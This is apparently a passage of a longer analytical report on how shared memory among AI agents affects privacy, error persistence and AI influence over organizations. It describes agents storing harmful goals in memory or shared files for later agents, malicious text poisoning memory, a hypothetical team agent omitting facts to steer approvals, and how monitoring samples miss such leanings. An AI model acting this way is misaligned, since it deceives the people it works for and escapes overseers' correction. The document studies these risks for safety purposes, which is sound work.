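*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains with MIXUA, a memory that sets who can read each lesson. The study had five simulated users and seven agents, each a language model plus the software that runs it, such as Opus 5 in Claude Code. A lesson could go to one user working with one agent, to one user with any agent, to one agent with any user, or to everybody. For example, a lesson about a software defect might go to everybody, and one about a preferred date format to a single user.

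The users repeated a set of mostly technical tasks over three rounds. They stated their preferences about documents only in the first round, so later success depended on memory. The table shows the percentage-point gain over agents without memory in the share of tasks passed in the second and third rounds.

| Memory | Gain on all tasks | Gain on tasks that only other users with other agents had tried | Preferences followed |
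|---|---|---|---|
| One user with one agent | 4.3 | 1.6 | 80% |
| One user with any agent | 8.8 | 3.3 | 37% |
| One store for everybody | 11.5 | 8.9 | 11% |
| MIXUA, with regular review of its entries | 16.3 | 13.9 | 89% |

The middle column is the best evidence here that one person's sessions can help another's, because the user had not attempted those tasks before. The advantage also held for tasks that nobody had attempted before. In a separate test with randomly assigned tasks, MIXUA gained 10.1 points on such tasks, compared with 5.5 for the single shared store. However, the main versions of MIXUA cost roughly 4 to 11 times as much per task as agents with no memory, when the cost of writing the memory is included.

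Wang and colleagues also measured how often private information leaked between users. They hid invented private facts in files that the agents might open during their work, and the agents using MIXUA opened such a file in 11% to 26% of attempts. MIXUA splits the record of each session into a reusable part and a protected part. A separate writer handles each part, and the writer that handles protected material can save entries only for the user whose session it came from. Four versions were each checked about 18,000 times. Three never put a private fact where other users could read it, and the fourth did so four times, or in 0.02% of checks.

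Preferences leaked more often, turning up in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. When the researchers instead gave protected material to a memory that all users of an agent shared, the rate was 26.3%. This suggests that separating material before the model writes its notes protects users better than relying on the model to sort everything afterward. But the users had no teams or departments, and each private fact belonged to one person, so MIXUA doesn't cover secrets that a few colleagues may share but the rest of the company may not see.

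### Errors and goals that outlast a session

In most of these experiments, an entry passed directly from one session to another. In real use, an assistant may build new entries on old ones, so the effect of an error can remain after the entry that introduced it is deleted. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues of a single agent that distilled its experience into reusable skills over many rounds. Some harmful skills lowered the agent's performance, and removing them recovered little of the loss. Removing every later skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

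A memory that records the origins of each entry makes such a search possible, but deletion can then remove much of the memory. In another system that Lin and colleagues cite, each note depends on everything the model could see while writing it. When the model summarized whole conversations, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the notes. When it worked with four turns at a time, the same request erased 3.8%. Someone who wants to undo mistakes later therefore has a reason to keep notes short and close to their sources.

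Outsiders may deliberately exploit stored notes. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that outside text rarely led agents to overwrite their own trusted files, but that malicious text already in those files could affect several later sessions.

An agent could also leave something for later agents on its own initiative. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) considers an agent that can't achieve a harmful goal in its current situation but can write to a memory that later sessions will read. The later agent doesn't start with that goal. According to Lin and colleagues, the researchers gave the first agents unusual goals through instructions, and these agents could store the goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the memory feature was off, some of the first agents used shared files instead.

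Because the goals came from instructions, the study doesn't show that assistants acquire such goals in ordinary use, but it does show how a goal could persist outside a model's weights. OpenAI removed the fault for everyone when it restored the older GPT-4o in April 2025, whereas a goal in a company's notes could remain after the provider replaced the model. The next agent to read those notes would be working for the same user if the memory were siloed, but could be working for a colleague if a team shared it.

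Storing a goal for a successor is far from gaining influence over people. The experiments on shared memory measured wrong answers, exposed facts, misused logins and completed tasks, mostly with simulated users. They are good evidence that conventions, errors and useful skills can pass from one user's sessions to another's. None of them tested whether an AI system's own influence grows in this way, which would require following a shared memory through many sessions with real people and checking whether its effect on their decisions increased as the notes built up.

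## Whether organizational memory removes the limit

Colleagues who share a project or a team agent have a common record, which strangers' assistants lack. An assistant at work can therefore steer people in light of what others in the same organization have done, largely escaping the limit that the argument from separate memories relies on. How much this matters to people outside the organization depends mostly on which organization it is.

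### What a shared record adds

Suppose a company wants to buy software from a new supplier, and the purchase needs approval from the department head, the finance office and the legal office. All three ask the same team agent about the supplier. One of the agent's notes correctly records that the supplier passed the company's security review, but that review covered an older product.

In a shared memory, the line can reach everyone who has to decide. With separate memories, it would have stayed in the notes of whoever first asked about the review, and the other two approvers might have called the security staff.

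The line stays until somebody deletes it, so it can also outlast the three people who approved it. If 15% of employees leave each year, the chance that all three are still there after five years is only about 9%. New approvers are less likely to know which product the line was about.

Shared notes also let the agent tailor what it tells one person to what another has done. Suppose the finance office sends the request back because the support contract costs too much. When the legal office asks for a summary, the agent may leave out the contract because its notes show that finance objected to it. Training that rewards getting purchases through could produce this habit without any scheme, but it is still coordinated influence. Separate memories would have prevented it by keeping finance's objection out of the legal office's session.

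### The arithmetic of three approvals

Suppose each approver has a 0.2 chance of wrongly approving a bad purchase. If their mistakes are independent, the purchase goes through with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8% of the time. If one shared entry misleads either all three or none, and has a 0.2 chance of misleading them, the purchase goes through 20% of the time. That is 25 times as often and, as with the five committee members, no single approver has become easier to fool. Most real cases would fall somewhere in between.

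| How the approvers decide | Bad purchases that go through |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% |
| By one shared entry in a tenth of cases, otherwise independently | 2.7% |
| Separately, but the agent adapts its case after hearing from the first | 3.2% |
| Two by the shared entry, the third from the original documents | 4% |
| All three by the shared entry | 20% |

The third row assumes that knowing the first approver's concerns doubles the agent's chance with each of the other two, which gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4. Even occasional reliance on a shared entry more than triples the error rate.

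The 0.8% figure may be too low for separate memories, because three assistants with the same weights might all misread the supplier's brochure in the same way. A shared memory could also make each approver more accurate by giving everyone the full security review. But if all three approvers succeed or fail together, each one's chance of error would have to fall from 20% to 0.8% to match three independent approvers.

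Companies may still prefer the shared record, because independent approvers also block more good purchases. If each wrongly refuses a good purchase 20% of the time, all three approve it only 51% of the time, compared with 80% if they always agree.

### What companies remembered before AI

A paper file could have misled the three approvers too. Walsh and Ungson argued in their 1991 article "Organizational Memory" that companies store information about what prompted past decisions and how they responded, and that this information affects new decisions when somebody retrieves it. They named five places where a company holds it: its individual employees, culture, procedures, division into roles and workplace layout. Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*, a summary of their work, adds that a shared understanding may stay the same even after key people leave.

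Walsh and Ungson also saw that such memory could harm a company. People may automatically repeat an old response when a situation needs a new one, and a company with a strong memory may be slower to adapt. Managers have limited knowledge when they decide what to record, and they take office politics into account. Later research has not settled whether organizations with better memories perform better.

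Companies have pooled information for as long as they have kept files. People wrote those files and decided who saw them, which gave influence to whoever controlled them, such as a clerk who had worked there for 30 years. A team agent writes the shared records itself, chooses what to show each person, and carries out work based on what it finds. Its influence could build up because its earlier notes help determine what it later tells people.

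Forgetting used to give organizations some protection from old mistakes, because the memos containing them were lost or went unread. An agent that searches ten years of notes in a second may bring back a mistake that no employee would have looked up.

Even a record of which notes the agent used would not show how they affected a decision. More than 300 articles had cited Walsh and Ungson (1991), but that count did not show which of its claims they had used. To find out, Anderson and Sun (2010), in *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, had to examine the passages that cited it. Similarly, a count of how often an agent retrieved a note would not show an administrator what the agent took from it.

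### How far one store reaches

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, equal to the combined staff of 50,000 firms with 10,000 employees each. An entry in one firm's memory would reach only that firm. Willison (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic told investors it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year. Even if each customer had 10,000 employees sharing one company memory, that would be 60 million people in 6,000 separate groups. The actual number of people sharing notes is presumably far lower, since some of these customers use Claude to run their own products.

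People can carry information between these groups. A contractor with two clients may teach one client's agent a procedure learned from the other's agent, much as Reddit users passed spores between chatbots. If two companies share a project or a chat channel, employees of both can paste the same text into their own assistants. These links are slow and patchy, and the people doing the copying can stop.

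A vendor that many companies share probably matters more. An accounting firm with 300 clients is a single tenant, so all its staff could follow one shared note about how to treat a certain kind of expense. The note would then affect 300 companies' accounts without entering those companies' own organizational memories. Confidentiality rules should keep one client's secrets from reaching another, but they don't stop a general accounting practice from spreading.

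Company memory is a small exception to the separation between consumers' memories, if measured by how many people can read one entry. The shared weights of a consumer model reach far more people than any company's notes do. But the number of readers is a poor measure of influence when those readers make decisions for others.

### Small organizations with large effects

An AI developer is one such organization. A few thousand people there decide how a model will behave, and hundreds of millions may then use it. The developer's staff also rely on AI more heavily than most.

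Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, set out ways to track how much AI development is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but didn't do any of the measured tasks entirely on its own. "Leading" seems to mean that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

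Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff had carried out the tasks and how much they had used AI, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Both could make the same error about Claude's role, so the rise since February is probably more reliable than the exact 26% figure.

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's amended securities filing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Writing code is different from deciding what to build, though. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a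 typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

That division may not last. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the danger as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads, for example by choosing the direction of research. Outside evidence also suggests that AI contributes considerably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

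#### From a note to a model

Suppose an agent at an AI developer saves a note in a research channel saying that a certain test for flattery is unreliable. Engineers and their agents read the note and stop relying much on the test. The next model turns out slightly more flattering, and the developer releases it to everyone. The note stays within the company's tenant boundary, but its effect reaches users through the model's weights, turning coordinated influence over a dozen engineers into summed influence over the public.

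With 500 million users, the lean of 0.01 from the earlier example would move about 2 million people across a dividing line. This route needs only one organization's memory, but it is possible rather than likely, because the note would first have to get through code review, other tests and the doubts of anyone who liked the flattery test.

The effect could also build up over generations of models if each helped train the next. The Decoder describes an Anthropic report on a future in which AI improves itself without people. The company warns that rare cases of misalignment could then compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

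Formal control of a developer can rest with very few people. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its stock market listing, gives a company owned by its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect most of the directors. Dividing authority this way resembles requiring two approvals, and how much protection it gives depends partly on whether the two groups get their information from different sources.

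#### Governments

A government has similar leverage. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power, the need for willing soldiers and officials. It describes three dangers: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having sole access to powerful capabilities.

None of these dangers depends on pooled memory. Training could give every copy of a model the same hidden loyalty, and a head of state could give orders in the ordinary way. Davidson and colleagues are also mainly concerned with people who use AI to gain power, while the argument from separate memories concerns influence that AI systems build up themselves. The first problem could still lead to the second, because a leader who has replaced officials with AI no longer has them to keep the AI in check.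 A shared government memory would also let AI agents adapt, for example by preparing one minister's briefing in light of what another ministry had refused. This ability could do more harm in a government than in a large firm, because it could affect a law or an army rather than a contract.

### Who reads the notes

Shared memory has one clear safety advantage. An administrator can search a single store and correct an entry for everyone at once. Comparing 5,000 private memories directly would require reading what 5,000 people had told their assistants.

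A provider can partly get around this with software. Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions used methods designed to protect users' privacy. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of screening individual conversations. After each reply, the software asks Claude what kind of harm the conversation involves, if any, and how urgently a person should review it.

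In tests on Claude Fable 5, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But the method looks for harmful requests by users. A slight lean in Claude's own answers would be much harder to catch, because it shows up only across many users and each assessment covers one conversation. The model making the assessment also has the same lean.

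A company's shared memory store makes access easier, but employees have limited time to read what it holds. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August, the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Instead of reading it all, many employees now spend time building tools to monitor the agents.

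Anthropic's monitoring shows how much software narrows what people see. According to IT之家, it flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks each week, and about 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. A separate system checks actions before agents take them, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or more than 20,000. Showing people the most worrying cases is a sensible use of their time, but it works only if the software identifies those cases correctly.

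Memory entries should be easier to read than all of an agent's output, because they are short. If a department's agent saves 200 entries a week and each takes a minute to check, one person could review them in under three and a half hours. Recognizing a bad entry is harder. The line about the supplier's security review was true, and a reviewer who had never heard of the older product would probably approve it.

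Random checks are more likely to catch a pattern across many entries than a single misleading entry. Suppose an administrator reads 50 randomly chosen entries from a memory store of 5,000. If 2% of the entries favor one supplier, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. If a single entry misleads all three approvers, the chance that the sample includes it is 1%.

Many companies investigate after something has visibly gone wrong. Kerner cites a VentureBeat survey in which 57% of enterprises had traced an agent's confidently wrong answer to missing or inconsistent context. But nobody has a reason to investigate a purchase that everyone approved. Austin Green, a developer Kerner quotes, argues that shared memory drifts faster than a single agent's memory because an outdated entry reaches people who never saw the session that produced it. Those people also lack the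 context to question it. Tencent's documents for Team Memory don't explain how to resolve conflicts between two agents' memories.

Outsiders see even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of its internal risk assessors. These evaluators could check for themselves how the company oversees its agents, but the public would still have to rely on what they were free to publish.

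### Which safeguards work against which kind of influence

The usual safeguards for shared memory mostly address coordination. They do much less about a lean that comes from the model.

| Safeguard | Summed influence | Cumulative influence | Coordinated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Little effect on a lean in the weights | Stops build-up across colleagues, but not within one person's notes or habits | Strong, because it removes information about other people |
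| Access rules | Little effect | Limit who reads an entry, not how long it lasts | Partial, since an agent with wide access can still combine facts |
| Review of entries | Little effect, unless reviewers look for patterns | Good against false or outdated entries | Catches explicit plans, but may miss selective use of true facts |
| Different models | Useful if their leans differ | Some help, if a new model questions old notes | Weak if they all read the same notes |

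Narrowing the memory's scope is the most direct way to address coordination, but it removes much of what companies want from a team agent. A compromise is to share procedures widely and keep notes about each person's objections, votes and preferences in that person's separate assistant memory. The agent could still use a colleague's method for checking a supplier without knowing which argument had worked on the finance office.

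By contrast, using several models mainly helps reduce the average lean across many users. If users are split equally among three models whose leans are unrelated, the average lean is typically about 58% as large as with one model. Real models are probably more alike than that, since even different models often gave matching answers in the coordination experiments. Using different models may also help very little if a company's three approvers each use a different one but all three models read the same misleading line.

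### Whether permissions and people keep the limit in place

A defender of the limit could say that shared memory allows less than this suggests. An agent can use only the accounts that administrators give it, and systems such as Tencent's keep new entries private until someone shares them. People also still make the important decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

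This is a good reply for most companies, because a furniture maker's shared notes don't give an AI system power over society. The company's agents can mislead a department, waste money or favor a supplier, but the damage is mostly limited to the company and its customers, and a manager can cancel a contract.

Permissions offer less protection in the purchase example, because all three approvers were entitled to read the misleading line. Their three signatures formally met the requirement for human review, but they had all relied on the same piece of evidence.

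Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the roughly 250,000 Claude conversations studied. People who delegate a task can still check the result, but the check is worth less if they ask the same agent whether the work is sound.

So the reply holds where reviewers have another source of information and enough time to use it. An organization can provide both without giving up shared memory. If the legal office always called the security staff before approving a supplier, bad purchases would go through 4% of the time instead of 20%, even if the call was no more reliable than the agent's notes. A developer could require that someone who hasn't read the agents' notes rerun the important safety tests before a release.
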